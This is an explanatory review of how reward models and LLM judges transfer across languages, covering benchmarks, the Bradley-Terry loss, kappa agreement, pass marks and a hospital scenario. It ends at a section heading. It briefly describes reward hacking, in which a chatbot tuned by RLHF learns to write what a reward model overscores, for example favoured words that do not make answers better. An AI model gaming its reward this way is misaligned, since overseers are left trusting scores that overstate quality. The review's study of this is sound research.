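# Grading answers across languages: how reward models transfer, and what medicine and law would need from automated grades

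## What is an automated grader, and how is it checked?

An automated grader is a program that scores answers written by a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers use automated graders because human grading is slow and expensive. Suppose a hospital in Seoul wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions in Korean. Its physicians can read a few hundred of the chatbot's answers, but not all of them. An engineer finds a free grader that was trained on people's choices between English answers. It runs on Korean text without an error message and gives one answer a score of 1.2 and another 0.2.

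The hospital now has to check whether a Korean physician would also rank the first answer above the second. Because it wants to set a pass mark, it also has to check whether a score of 1.2 means the same quality in Korean as in English. The first check can't replace the second, because a grader can rank answers correctly within each language and still give equally good answers different scores in different languages.

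The hospital's situation is common. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) observed in *M-RewardBench* that developers train and evaluate these graders mainly in English. Cross-lingual transfer is the use of a grader in a language other than the one it was trained to grade in.

### Reward models

The engineer's grader is a reward model: a model trained on human preferences that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number for the answer's quality. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the usual construction. Developers copy a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number. They then train the copy on records of people who saw a prompt with two answers and chose one. (In some datasets another language model made the choice.)

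The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It turns the two rewards into a probability that people prefer the first answer:

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r_1 − r_2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, follows from it. Write r_w for the reward of the answer people chose and r_l for the reward of the answer they rejected:

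loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

With rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the two rewards were swapped, the difference would be −1, σ(−1) would be 0.27 and the loss would be 1.31. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over the dataset. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula in this form. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) prints it without the minus sign and the logarithm. This must be a slip, because a model that minimised the printed version would learn to score the rejected answer higher.

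The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 also give 0.31. Rafailov and colleagues state that if two reward functions differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they imply the same preferences, and no amount of paired data can tell them apart. A Korean question and its English translation are different prompts, so the loss does not force their answers onto a common scale. The scales may still roughly coincide because the same network produces both, but training does not guarantee this, so it has to be measured.

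A score of zero also doesn't mark the line between good and bad answers. Lambert and colleagues plotted the scores of several reward models and found that few of the models had scores centred on zero.

Another way to train a reward model does fix the scale, at least for the data at hand. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, used summaries that human raters had labelled good or bad one at a time, without comparing them. A model trained as an ordinary classifier on such labels has a fixed reference point, because a score of zero means even odds that a rater would call the summary good. This kind of data would suit a hospital that wants a pass mark.

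### Rewards hidden in a tuned chatbot

Some graders never had a scoring layer. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a method by which Rafailov and colleagues skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot itself on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. They showed that the adjusted chatbot then contains a reward, which anyone can read off from two probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

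Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the probability that the tuned model assigns to the answer, π_ref is the probability that the model assigned before tuning, and β is a constant that limits how far tuning may move the model. An answer scores high if tuning made it more likely. If β = 0.1 and tuning raised an answer's log-probability from −52 to −40, its score, leaving Z aside, is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2. A second answer whose log-probability rose from −52 to −50 scores 0.2.

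Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write, so it is infeasible to compute in practice. Two answers to the same prompt can still be ranked without it, because the term is the same for both and cancels. A single answer's score is harder to interpret, because the missing term varies from prompt to prompt. Gureja and colleagues call graders of this kind "implicit reward models" and graders with a scoring layer "classifier reward models".

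Lambert and colleagues found that models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) were more common than classifiers, but that they varied more in performance and generalized poorly to older datasets of human preferences.

### LLM judges

A general language model can also be prompted to grade an answer or to choose the better of two, and is then called an LLM judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of this practice. It described prompts that show two answers and ask for the better one or a tie, prompts that ask for a score for one answer, and prompts that add a reference solution. A judge can also explain its verdict in words, whereas a reward model gives only a number. The strongest judge in the study, GPT-4, agreed with human choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed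 with each other.

They also measured how often the judges failed. When they showed a judge two very similar answers and then swapped the order, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first in 75% of cases. When they padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of the answer's own list, which added no information, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. On mathematics problems, GPT-4 marked a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution.

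These judges are long out of date, so we can't assume the percentages apply to current ones. The checks are still worth repeating on any new judge. The first is easy, since it only involves running each comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the verdict is the same both times.

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points, for the judge to apply. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) followed the normal arrangement, giving its LLM judges a standard rubric with a scale from 1 to 5 and its reward models only the prompt and the answer. A classifier reward model's criteria are in its parameters, where the hospital cannot inspect or edit them. With a judge, the hospital can add a criterion to the prompt, such as requiring an answer about chest pain to mention emergency care, but the judge may not apply it properly.

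Some judges are trained specifically to grade. *JudgeBench* (2024) distinguishes judges that are only prompted from those that are fine-tuned. *FairJudge* (2026) lists Prometheus, which is trained to grade against explicit rubrics, and a related multilingual model, M-Prometheus. Below, "grader" means both reward models and LLM judges.

### What people do with the grades

The simplest use of a grader is to compare chatbots. The hospital could ask two vendors' chatbots the same 500 questions and count how often the grader scores the first vendor's answer higher.

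Developers use reward models most heavily in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to raise its scores. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its original version. The chatbot learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers that don't deserve their high scores.

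Best-of-N sampling leaves the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot writes several answers to one question, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. A filter releases only answers that score above a pass mark, and the rest go to a human or are discarded. Developers filter training data in the same way.

These uses place different demands on a grader. Best-of-N compares answers to a single prompt, normally in a single language, so adding a constant to all Korean scores does not change which answer is chosen. Rafailov and colleagues similarly proved that in RLHF, an offset that depends only on the prompt does not change the ideal trained model. With the filter, as Zhou and colleagues point out, practitioners usually choose one cut-off and apply it everywhere. A constant added to all Korean scores then changes which Korean answers reach patients.

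### The measures

Pairwise accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which the grader scores the human-preferred answer higher. It measures only how well the grader ranks answers. Guessing gives 50%.

The highest pairwise accuracy a grader can reach depends on the people who supplied the preferences. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling for older preference datasets at 60 to 70%, because annotators often disagreed about which answer was better. Wu and colleagues report that human raters agreed on 63% of English reference summaries in their dataset, and that PaLM-2-L, a Google language model acting as judge, agreed with humans 65% of the time. A pairwise accuracy of 65% would be poor on questions with a provably right answer, but it may be the highest achievable on matters of taste.

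The pointwise score is the score a grader gives to one answer on its own, and the acceptance rate is the share of answers whose pointwise score is above a fixed pass mark. A grader can have the same pairwise accuracy in two languages but different acceptance rates. In an invented example, a good and a bad English answer score 1.2 and 0.2, and faithful Korean translations of them score 2.2 and 1.2. The grader ranks both pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 100% in each language. But with a pass mark of 1.0, it accepts only the good answer in English and both answers in Korean. Zhou and colleagues found shifts of this kind in real graders.

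Neither measure compares the grader's verdicts with a physician's, answer by answer. For that the hospital needs a measure of agreement. McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, gives the traditional one, percent agreement: the number of cases in which two raters agree, divided by all cases. Its defect is that raters who are guessing also agree some of the time. The statistician Jacob Cohen, as McHugh recounts, developed kappa in the 1960s to deal with this. With P_o for the observed agreement and P_e for the agreement that chance alone would produce,

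kappa = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the chance level. Suppose that a physician and the grader both mark the same 200 Korean answers.

| | Physician passes | Physician fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 140 | 20 | 160 |
| Grader fails | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

They agree on 160 answers, which is 80%. Each also passes 80% of the answers. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both pass an answer 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so P_e is 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

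The first row should worry the hospital, because the grader passed 20 of the 40 answers that the physician failed. A grader that passed every answer would have the same raw agreement with the physician, 160 of 200 or 80%, but it would catch no bad answers and its kappa would be 0.

Researchers have no settled view on whether 0.375 is acceptable. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of agreement between observers, uses a well-known scale on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", but describes the boundaries as arbitrary. *A Test of Reliability*, a study of physicians' diagnoses, uses a different scale on which 0.21 to 0.39 is "minimal".

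Kappa also depends on how common bad answers are. *Using a new interrater reliability method* (Aghajani and Asgarian, 2019) raises this as an objection to using kappa. Suppose instead that the physician and the grader each pass 100 of the 200 answers and agree on 80 passes and 80 failures. Raw agreement is again 80%, but kappa is now 0.6. Two hospitals with chatbots of different quality could therefore report different kappas for graders that make the same number of mistakes. Publishing the whole table seems safer than publishing any single figure from it, and in medicine the number of bad answers that passed probably matters more than kappa.

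Researchers who grade in many languages often also check whether the grader ranks whole chatbots in the same order as people do. This agreement can look better than agreement on single answers, because errors on single answers can cancel out in a ranking. Those errors still matter to a patient who receives one of the misjudged answers. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of multilingual grading, describes one study in which human and machine rankings of models agreed well (a rank correlation of 0.76), while kappa on individual comparisons averaged 0.49 and agreement was markedly lower in Bengali and Odia. The review also lists studies that did not compare the grader with humans.

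### RewardBench

Most of what researchers know about reward models comes from an English test, RewardBench. Lambert and colleagues built it from 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The grader scores the two answers separately and is counted as correct if the preferred one scores higher. Because human disagreement limits how accurate a grader can appear, the team looked for pairs with a checkable reason for the preference, such as a bug or a wrong fact, and had people verify them.

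| Section | Pairs | Typical pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | An answer from a strong model against one from a weak model |
| Chat Hard | 456 | A correct answer against a well-written one that misses the question |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal against a harmful reply, or a helpful reply against a needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or mathematics against a faulty version |

The headline score is the average of the section scores, not the percentage correct across all 2,985 items. Code and mathematics have equal weight within the Reasoning section, and the original version also includes a set of older preference collections at half weight.

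The sections differ greatly in difficulty. ArmoRM, the best open model in the 2024 paper, scored 96.9% on Chat and 76.8% on Chat Hard. Starling-RM-34B, another leading model, scored 91.9% on one group of Chat Hard pairs, taken from an ordinary chat test, in which the two answers differed modestly in quality. It scored 31.3%, well below chance, on a group where the rejected answer was a polished reply to a slightly different question. A hospital's grader would need to catch answers like these, such as a fluent answer about the wrong drug.

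Scores on the test rose quickly after 2024, and it now separates good graders less well. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, most of them new questions from real users. On most prompts the grader must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. Researchers still use both tests; *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, reports results on each.

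A grader's test score seems to predict how useful it will be for best-of-N, but the link is much weaker for training. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers across seven standard tests, and the quality of the picks correlated with the RewardBench 2 score at 0.87. When they used 17 reward models for training, very poor ones produced poor chatbots, but all those scoring between about 50 and 68 produced much the same result. Some top scorers did badly because they derived from a different base model than the chatbot in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation among the top models between the original RewardBench score and the quality of the chatbots trained with them. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy on such a test is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

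None of this tests the filter the hospital has in mind. RewardBench compares two answers to the same prompt and never applies a pass mark, so a grader loses no points if all its scores are shifted far up or down. It also has no section on medicine or law. Researchers testing graders in other languages have mostly translated RewardBench, as Gureja and colleagues did for 23 languages, and the translated versions have the same two gaps.

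## Does a reward model trained in one language rank answers correctly in another?

A reward model trained in one language usually ranks answers correctly in another, but less accurately than in its training language. The loss varies a lot with the language and the base model. In 2024 tests, reward models lost from about 2 to more than 13 points of pairwise accuracy when researchers switched from English to other languages. The better reward models of 2025 and 2026 lose one or two points on average. Most of these figures come from tests translated from English, and the few results on other material vary more.

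A grader's training should transfer between languages to some extent because the language model it is built on has usually processed text in many languages. If that model handles a Korean answer and its English translation in similar ways, what the scoring layer learns from English pairs should partly apply to Korean ones. Wu and colleagues also assume that a good answer remains good in translation. They consider this safe for most tasks but expect it to fail where quality depends on culture. The assumption also seems likely to fail in law, because a correct answer about eviction in one country may be wrong in another.

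### Native ratings in six languages

Wu and colleagues used human ratings collected separately in each language, which most later work lacks. For summaries, they trained one reward model on about 14,000 English ratings and one each for German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese on about 8,000 ratings per language. For chat, they used ranked answers in English, Spanish and Russian from OpenAssistant, an open collection of conversations.

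They then used every reward model to steer a text generator in every language, either by best-of-64 sampling or by reinforcement learning. Evaluators compared the steered output with the same generator's unsteered output. A win rate of 50% would mean that steering had not improved the output.

Self-described native or advanced speakers evaluated outputs in English and Spanish. For summaries with reinforcement learning, they preferred the steered generator in all twelve pairings, with win rates from 58.7% to 66.2%. Steering with the Vietnamese reward model gave the best English summaries (66.2%, against 61.4% with the English one), and steering with the English reward model gave the best Spanish summaries (65.9%, against 62.7% with the Spanish one). In chat, the Spanish reward model had a win rate of 71.4% on English conversations, compared with 67.6% for the English one. On Spanish conversations,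 the English reward model's win rate was only 52.0%, compared with 56.4% for the Spanish one.

These figures are better evidence for transfer in general than for any ranking of the languages. Each summary figure comes from 250 comparisons and each chat figure from 100, so the margins of error are about ±6 and ±10 points, respectively. The Vietnamese lead over English could be due to chance, and 52.0% is indistinguishable from no improvement.

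The team used PaLM-2-L to judge every pairing of reward model language and summary language. With best-of-64 selection, the English reward model ranked first in all six languages. In the five languages other than English, it averaged a 64.7% win rate, compared with 59.3% for the reward models trained in the same language as the summaries. The Russian and Vietnamese reward models both fell below 50% on German and English summaries, so choosing by their scores was slightly worse than not choosing.

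An alternative is to translate the English ratings into the target language and train a new reward model on them. The team tried this with Google Translate in all 30 cross-language pairings. Using the foreign reward model directly gave an average win rate of 58.8%, compared with 57.5% for training on translated data. The difference is small, but the direct method also takes less work because one reward model serves every language.

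### Accuracy tells a different story from win rates

A win rate measures the output of a generator steered by the reward model, so it tests the reward model's judgments only indirectly. Wu and colleagues also checked those judgments directly, by comparing each reward model's verdict on held-out summaries with the human label of good or bad.

| Language of the summaries | Reward model trained in that language | Reward model trained in English | Giving every summary the commoner label |
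|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.0% | 62.2% | 52.9% |
| Spanish | 72.3% | 67.9% | 63.1% |
| Russian | 65.7% | 66.3% | 55.1% |
| Turkish | 73.2% | 66.5% | 56.2% |
| Vietnamese | 71.3% | 70.8% | 67.9% |

The native reward model was more accurate than the English one in four of these five languages, and its average lead across all five was 4 points. In German, it led by almost 9 points. When English is included, the native model was the most accurate of the six models in every language except Russian.

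Because the test measures whether each summary falls on the right side of a fixed cut-off, some of the loss may come from the cut-off rather than the ranking.

The chat data do test ranking, since they consist of pairs. The English reward model did about as well as the Spanish one on Spanish pairs (68.4% against 67.8%) and better than the Russian one on Russian pairs (76.3% against 64.4%). But the Russian model was trained on only 2,627 pairs, compared with 22,076 for the English one, and the Russian test had only 135 pairs. A rule that ranked answers only by length scored 68.1% in Spanish, about the same as either reward model, although the reward models agreed with it on only 72.6% of pairs and so were measuring more than length.

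These results suggest that native ratings are worth having when there are thousands of them, and that English ratings are better when native ones are scarce. A hospital that wants a grader for best-of-N in Korean could reasonably start with one trained on English ratings. The German row gives reason for caution if the hospital plans to set a pass mark.

### Why would a foreign reward model ever do better?

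Wu and colleagues think the cause is over-fitting. Suppose a Spanish reward model has learned from its training data to give extra points for certain Spanish words. A Spanish generator steered by it will learn to use those words, and its score will rise without its summaries improving. An English reward model may have similar quirks, but they involve English words, which a Spanish generator rarely writes.

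They tested this by using a linear regression to predict each reward model's scores from word counts alone. The better the prediction, the more the reward model resembles a word counter. Word counts explained 65% of the variation in scores when a reward model graded its own language and 63% when it graded another. The direction of the difference fits the explanation, but 2 percentage points seems too small to account for the 7-point advantage that PaLM-2-L gave the English reward model on Russian and Turkish summaries.

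Another possibility is that PaLM-2-L shared the English reward model's biases. On Spanish chat, it ranked the English reward model above the Spanish one (65.0% to 62.4%), while human evaluators ranked the Spanish one higher (56.4% to 52.0%). The human sample is too small to show whether PaLM-2-L was biased.

The team found no way to predict which languages would transfer well, so transfer to a new language has to be tested. They tried the amount of text in the base model's training data, the amount of preference data, grammatical features and script, and none of them worked. A reward model's accuracy in the target language didn't predict its usefulness for steering either, and the two rankings of source languages correlated at only 0.1. Adding German ratings to the English ones brought no noticeable improvement.

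### Is English a lingua franca?

Hong and colleagues made a stronger claim, that English preference data serve as a lingua franca for reward models. They collected 86,000 English preference pairs and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a reward model on each version, starting from two small multilingual models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, and tested the reward models on RewardBench translated into the same four languages.

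With these 3-billion-parameter models, English training gave the best average results in every language, by 4.8 points for Llama and 3.2 for Qwen. The advantage nearly disappears in an appendix's results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Test language | Lead of English training, Llama 3B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +4.3 | +2.6 | −0.9 |
| Italian | +6.0 | +3.2 | +0.9 |
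| Korean | +4.3 | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| Chinese | +4.6 | +2.8 | +1.1 |

At 7 billion parameters, English was the best training language only on the Korean test, where it led by 0.3 points. On the Chinese test, the reward model trained on Spanish scored 73.2%, the one trained on English 70.7%, and the one trained on Chinese 69.6%.

The results also differ widely between sections of the test. On Chinese chat questions, English training did worse than Chinese training by 14.0 points with Llama and 11.1 with Qwen 3B. The English-trained Llama got 54.7% of these pairs right, not far above guessing. On Chinese code and mathematics, English training did better by 26.7 and 16.9 points. Without code and mathematics, English training does worse on average, by 2.8 points with Llama and 1.8 with Qwen 3B. Patients' questions look more like chat than like code, so a Chinese hospital should give the chat result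 more weight than the overall average.

The main weakness of the lingua franca claim is that it rests on a comparison with a Korean reward model trained only on machine-translated English preferences, errors included. The experiment therefore shows that, at least in small models, training on English data works better than training on a translation of the same data. That agrees with Wu and colleagues' result on translated ratings, but it leaves open how English data would compare with native speakers' preferences. In the summary data, where native ratings were also tested, they mostly gave higher accuracy.

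Hong and colleagues explain the English advantage by what training does to the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers into which it converts a text. They fed the same passage in five languages to each reward model, stacked the five resulting lists into a matrix, and computed

f = σ_1 / (σ_1 + σ_2 + σ_3 + σ_4 + σ_5)

where the σ's are the singular values of the matrix, with the largest first. If all five languages produce lists pointing in the same direction, only σ_1 is above zero and f is 1. If the lists are equally long and at right angles to each other, f is 0.2. English training left f closest to its value in the original model, and Korean training raised it most. On their account, the original representations already distinguish languages and tasks well, so training that flattens them makes the reward model generalize worse.

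This is plausible and fits the accuracy results, since Llama's representations collapsed more than Qwen's and non-English training also hurt Llama's accuracy more. But it's a correlation across a handful of models, and noise in the translated text, rather than the language itself, could cause both the collapse and the lower accuracy.

In the appendix results, every model trained in a language other than English did better on the original English test than on the version translated into its training language. The Korean-trained Llama, for example, scored 79.6% in English and 67.3% in Korean. Either the underlying models understand English better, or translation made the test harder, or, probably, both.

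### How much accuracy do graders lose outside English?

Hong and colleagues built the reward models they compared. Gureja and colleagues instead tested how existing graders perform in another language. They translated RewardBench with Google Translate and removed items that make no sense outside English, such as a request for two words that rhyme with "moon", which left 2,869 pairs per language. They describe the test as covering 23 languages, but the results table has 22 columns, none of them English. They probably counted simplified and traditional Chinese separately.

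Translation could also have reversed which answer is better, so native speakers checked a sample in three languages. At first, their choices matched the original labels in 80 to 87% of cases. Most disagreements concerned safety items on which the speaker preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The team discussed these with the speakers and treated them as annotation errors. After the team filtered and corrected the data, agreement was 94.2% in Hindi, 95.3% in Indonesian and 98.0% in Spanish. These final figures are therefore not fully independent of the original labels.

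LLM judges, which the paper calls generative reward models, lost 3 points on average compared with English, while classifier and implicit reward models lost more than 8. The worst judge lost 6 points, and the worst classifier and implicit models lost more than 13. The differences are even larger in some languages, as a selection from the table shows.

| Grader | Type | Spanish | Korean | Chinese | Hindi | Hebrew | Persian | All languages |
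|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Judge | 84.7 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 82.4 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Judge | 77.6 | 74.3 | 75.3 | 76.8 | 75.0 | 75.5 | 76.6 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Classifier | 79.8 | 75.4 | 79.0 | 72.9 | 64.0 | 74.2 | 76.2 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Classifier | 75.4 | 70.5 | 72.0 | 60.9 | 70.3 | 64.4 | 70.5 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B RM | Classifier | 74.8 | 62.6 | 65.7 | 56.3 | 57.2 | 57.7 | 66.9 |
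| Tülu 2 13B DPO | Implicit | 72.1 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 59.4 | 59.8 | 57.5 | 68.1 |

Gemma 2 9B and URM Llama 3.1 8B have nearly the same overall average, but URM scores slightly higher in Spanish and 11 points lower in Hebrew. The Tülu 2.5 reward model does reasonably well in Spanish but only a little better than guessing in Hindi.

Averaged over all 23 graders in the table, accuracy was highest in Portuguese (70.5%) and lowest in Persian (64.1%). Gureja and colleagues name Arabic as the lowest, at 62.8%, but this doesn't match their table. They find that graders tend to do better in languages with more available text and in languages written in Latin or Cyrillic script. There are many exceptions, including Persian, which they classify as a high-resource language despite its low accuracy.

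The loss also varied with the kind of question. Among the ten best graders, the URM classifier and Tülu 2 13B DPO each lost more than 20 points on ordinary chat, while none of the seven judges lost more than 3. One of the judges, Llama 3.1 70B, however, lost 11.6 points on the Chat Hard pairs and 8.5 on safety. The average loss was smallest on code and mathematics, at 2.3 points.

Accuracy doesn't show whether a grader makes the same decisions in each language, so the team computed kappa between each grader's verdicts in English and its verdicts on the same pairs in translation. No grader was fully consistent, and higher accuracy did not always mean greater consistency. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate on average than Llama 3 70B but changed its verdicts more from language to language.

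The judges transferred better than the reward models in these results, but the two groups also differ in size and base model, so the type of grader may not explain the gap. Mistral 7B Instruct, a small prompted judge, ranged from 55.2% in Hebrew to 65.0% in Spanish, a much wider spread than Gemma's. This suggests that the underlying model's command of the language matters at least as much as the type of grader. Results from 2026, described below, support this reading.

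The percentages also depend on which translated version of the test is used. GPT-4o scored 79.8% in Chinese on this version of RewardBench and 72.1% on the version that Hong and colleagues made. In Spanish the two versions differed by only 1.5 points. The two teams filtered and prompted differently, and Gureja and colleagues found that a better translation system alone could raise scores by 1 to 3 points, so we can compare graders' scores only within the same version.

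### Where graders stand now

The graders in that table are at least two years old, and newer ones do much better on the same test. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues tested a wide range of them in October 2025 on the English RewardBench, its multilingual version and MM-Eval, an 18-language test that Son and colleagues published in 2024. MM-Eval includes material that is not simply translated from English. Gureja and colleagues point out that its questions differ between languages, so its scores can't show how much worse a grader does in Korean than in English. They can show whether graders that do well on translated questions also do well on others.

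| Grader | English RewardBench | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 72.1 | 67.3 | 60.9 |
| M-Prometheus 7B | 76.8 | 77.5 | 69.7 |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 79.7 | 79.5 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 80.6 | 77.2 | 78.0 |
| Nemotron-Multilingual 49B | 89.6 | 89.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.7 | 88.5 | 84.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.3 | 89.1 | 85.0 |
| mR3-Qwen3-14B | 90.8 | 89.2 | 86.1 |

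On the translated test, the gap between English and the multilingual average is now 0.6 to 1.6 points for the four best graders in the table. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-120B, are general open-weight models that were not trained specifically to grade.

Nemotron-Multilingual, a judge trained on preference data in 13 languages, matches mR3 on M-RewardBench, which uses translated questions, but scores almost 10 points lower on MM-Eval. A developer who compared the two only on translated questions would miss this difference.

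Anugraha and colleagues also used IndoPref, a preference test in Indonesian. Their own grader did best, at 74.1%, while M-Prometheus 14B got 48.2%, about what guessing would give. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo scored 83.9% on the Indonesian part of M-RewardBench. The two tests may differ in difficulty as well as in origin, so translation may not explain the whole gap. The lower score on IndoPref is still a reason for more caution about automated grading in Indonesian.

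M-Prometheus, trained on 480,000 examples in six languages, shows how much depends on the starting model. On M-RewardBench, the 7-billion-parameter version beats the older Prometheus of the same size by 10 points. The 14-billion-parameter version beats Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size, by only 2.3 points on that benchmark and scores slightly below it on MM-Eval.

English-only training also limits reward models less than it used to. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) chose Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B to score answers in several European languages. Its developers built it on the multilingual Qwen3-8B and trained it only on English preferences. It scored 88.2% on M-RewardBench, almost 5 points above the best judge in the 2024 table. So a reward model that outputs only a score can transfer well if its base model can handle the languages.

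The scores of the two judges that Zhang and colleagues tested were further apart. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reached 90.8%, the highest M-RewardBench result given here. Magistral-Small-2509, a 24-billion-parameter model from September 2025, scored 78.9%, below the older GPT-4 Turbo, so a newer model isn't necessarily a better judge.

They then used the English-trained reward model to tune EuroLLM-9B, a European chatbot. EuroLLM-9B generated 64 answers to each prompt in seven languages, including English, and the reward model's scores determined the chosen and rejected answers for preference tuning. With Qwen3.6 as judge, the chatbot tuned on all seven languages beat the original in each one, winning 53.8% to 58.4% of comparisons. With Magistral as judge, it won 51.1% to 56.9%. The gains are modest, and the six languages besides English (Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish) are all closely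 related to English or have plenty of text available. But the experiment needed no preference data in any of the six.

A hospital in Seoul should not rely too heavily on these averages, because a grader can score much lower in a single language. URM Llama 3.1 8B averaged 76.2% in 2024 but scored 64.0% in Hebrew. The hospital needs the Korean score for the exact grader it intends to use, preferably on questions first written in Korean.

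### Should the grader work in English or in the language of the answer?

Someone who prompts a judge to grade a Korean answer has to decide which language to write the rubric in and which language the judge should reason in before giving a verdict. Anugraha and colleagues designed mR3 partly to answer these questions.

They began with over 3 million examples in 125 languages, covering human preferences, general knowledge, code, mathematics and safety. Where an example had no rubric, GPT-4.1 wrote one. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded each example in three ways:

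- with an English rubric and English reasoning
- with a rubric in the language of the answer and English reasoning
- with both in the language of the answer

The team kept an example only if all three gradings were correct. They also dropped examples that the smaller GPT-OSS-20B solved on all five attempts, since a model would learn little from them. They selected 100,000 mostly hard examples, in 72 languages, from the 441,199 that remained. They then trained Qwen3 models of three sizes to reproduce the larger model's reasoning, explanation and score, starting with the easiest examples.

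Because the three sets of training data contain the same examples, a difference in results should come from the language of the rubric and the reasoning. Accuracy was highest when both were in English, and almost as high with a translated rubric and English reasoning, especially in the larger models. It was lowest when the models reasoned in the language of the answer, but training raised it most in that case. Trained models reasoning in the language of the answer were more accurate than untrained models working entirely in English.

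The selection rule may make the three arrangements look more alike than they are, because it kept out of the training set any example that GPT-OSS-120B graded correctly only when reasoning in Korean or only when reasoning in English. The comparison could therefore understate the effect of language on questions that depend on local wording or knowledge.

If the grader reasons in English, a Korean physician who wants to check why it failed an answer has to read the explanation in English, a drawback that accuracy scores don't measure. The team asked 20 native speakers of 12 languages to rate reasoning written in their own language on a scale from 1 to 3. mR3 averaged 2.78 for factual correctness and 2.67 for logic, compared with 2.06 and 2.05 for the Qwen3 model it started from. Several raters said they preferred reasoning in their own language to English reasoning. It seems sensible for a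 hospital to take the verdict from the English setup and use the Korean one when a person has to review the case, after checking on real cases that the two seldom disagree.

How much this kind of training helps depends on the starting model. It raised DeepSeek-R1-14B from 68.5% to 87.1% on M-RewardBench, but Qwen3-14B only from 88.5% to 89.2%. On INCLUDE, a test of regional and cultural knowledge in 44 languages, Qwen3-14B rose from 69.7% to 70.6%. It already scored above 93% on a mathematics test in 11 languages. Training a model to grade does not seem to teach it many local facts, and a grader that doesn't know a country's drug names or court procedures can't reliably judge answers about them.

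The reward model that graded better on these tests did not clearly produce a better chatbot either. The team tuned the same chatbot separately with mR3 and Nemotron-Multilingual, then compared the results with GPT-4.1-mini on open-ended questions in 23 languages. The chatbot's win rate rose from 39.1% to 45.2% with mR3 and to 47.0% with Nemotron, which had trailed by almost 10 points on MM-Eval. On the INCLUDE knowledge test, the chatbot tuned with mR3 scored higher, at 68.8% compared with 66.1% for Nemotron.

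### Ranking answers written in different languages

In all these experiments, the grader compared answers written in the same language, except in a variant where Zhang and colleagues pooled their languages. In *Best-of-L*, Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2026) had chatbots solve school mathematics problems in eight languages and had one grader pick the best solution across all eight. This raised accuracy by 7 to 13 percentage points, depending on the chatbot, compared with the average across languages when the grader picked the best of eight solutions in a single language. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 81.3% to 92.4%.

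Part of the gain comes from access to English, the chatbots' strongest language. When the chatbots could write many solutions in English, picking among those alone worked better than picking across languages, although some pools without English beat some that included it. The grader also had an unusual advantage because Rajaee and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of solutions labelled correct and incorrect in every language, which gives its scores a similar reference point across languages. Medical and legal answers rarely come with labels as clear as those for maths problems.

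## Does the same score mean the same thing in two languages?

The same score usually doesn't mean the same thing in two languages. When researchers gave graders the same answers in 23 languages, the average score changed with the language, and far more answers passed a single pass mark in some languages than in others. The best recent judge gives nearly the same yes-or-no verdicts in every language on questions with a known right answer, but its graded scores are much less dependable.

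### Why training leaves the level of scores open

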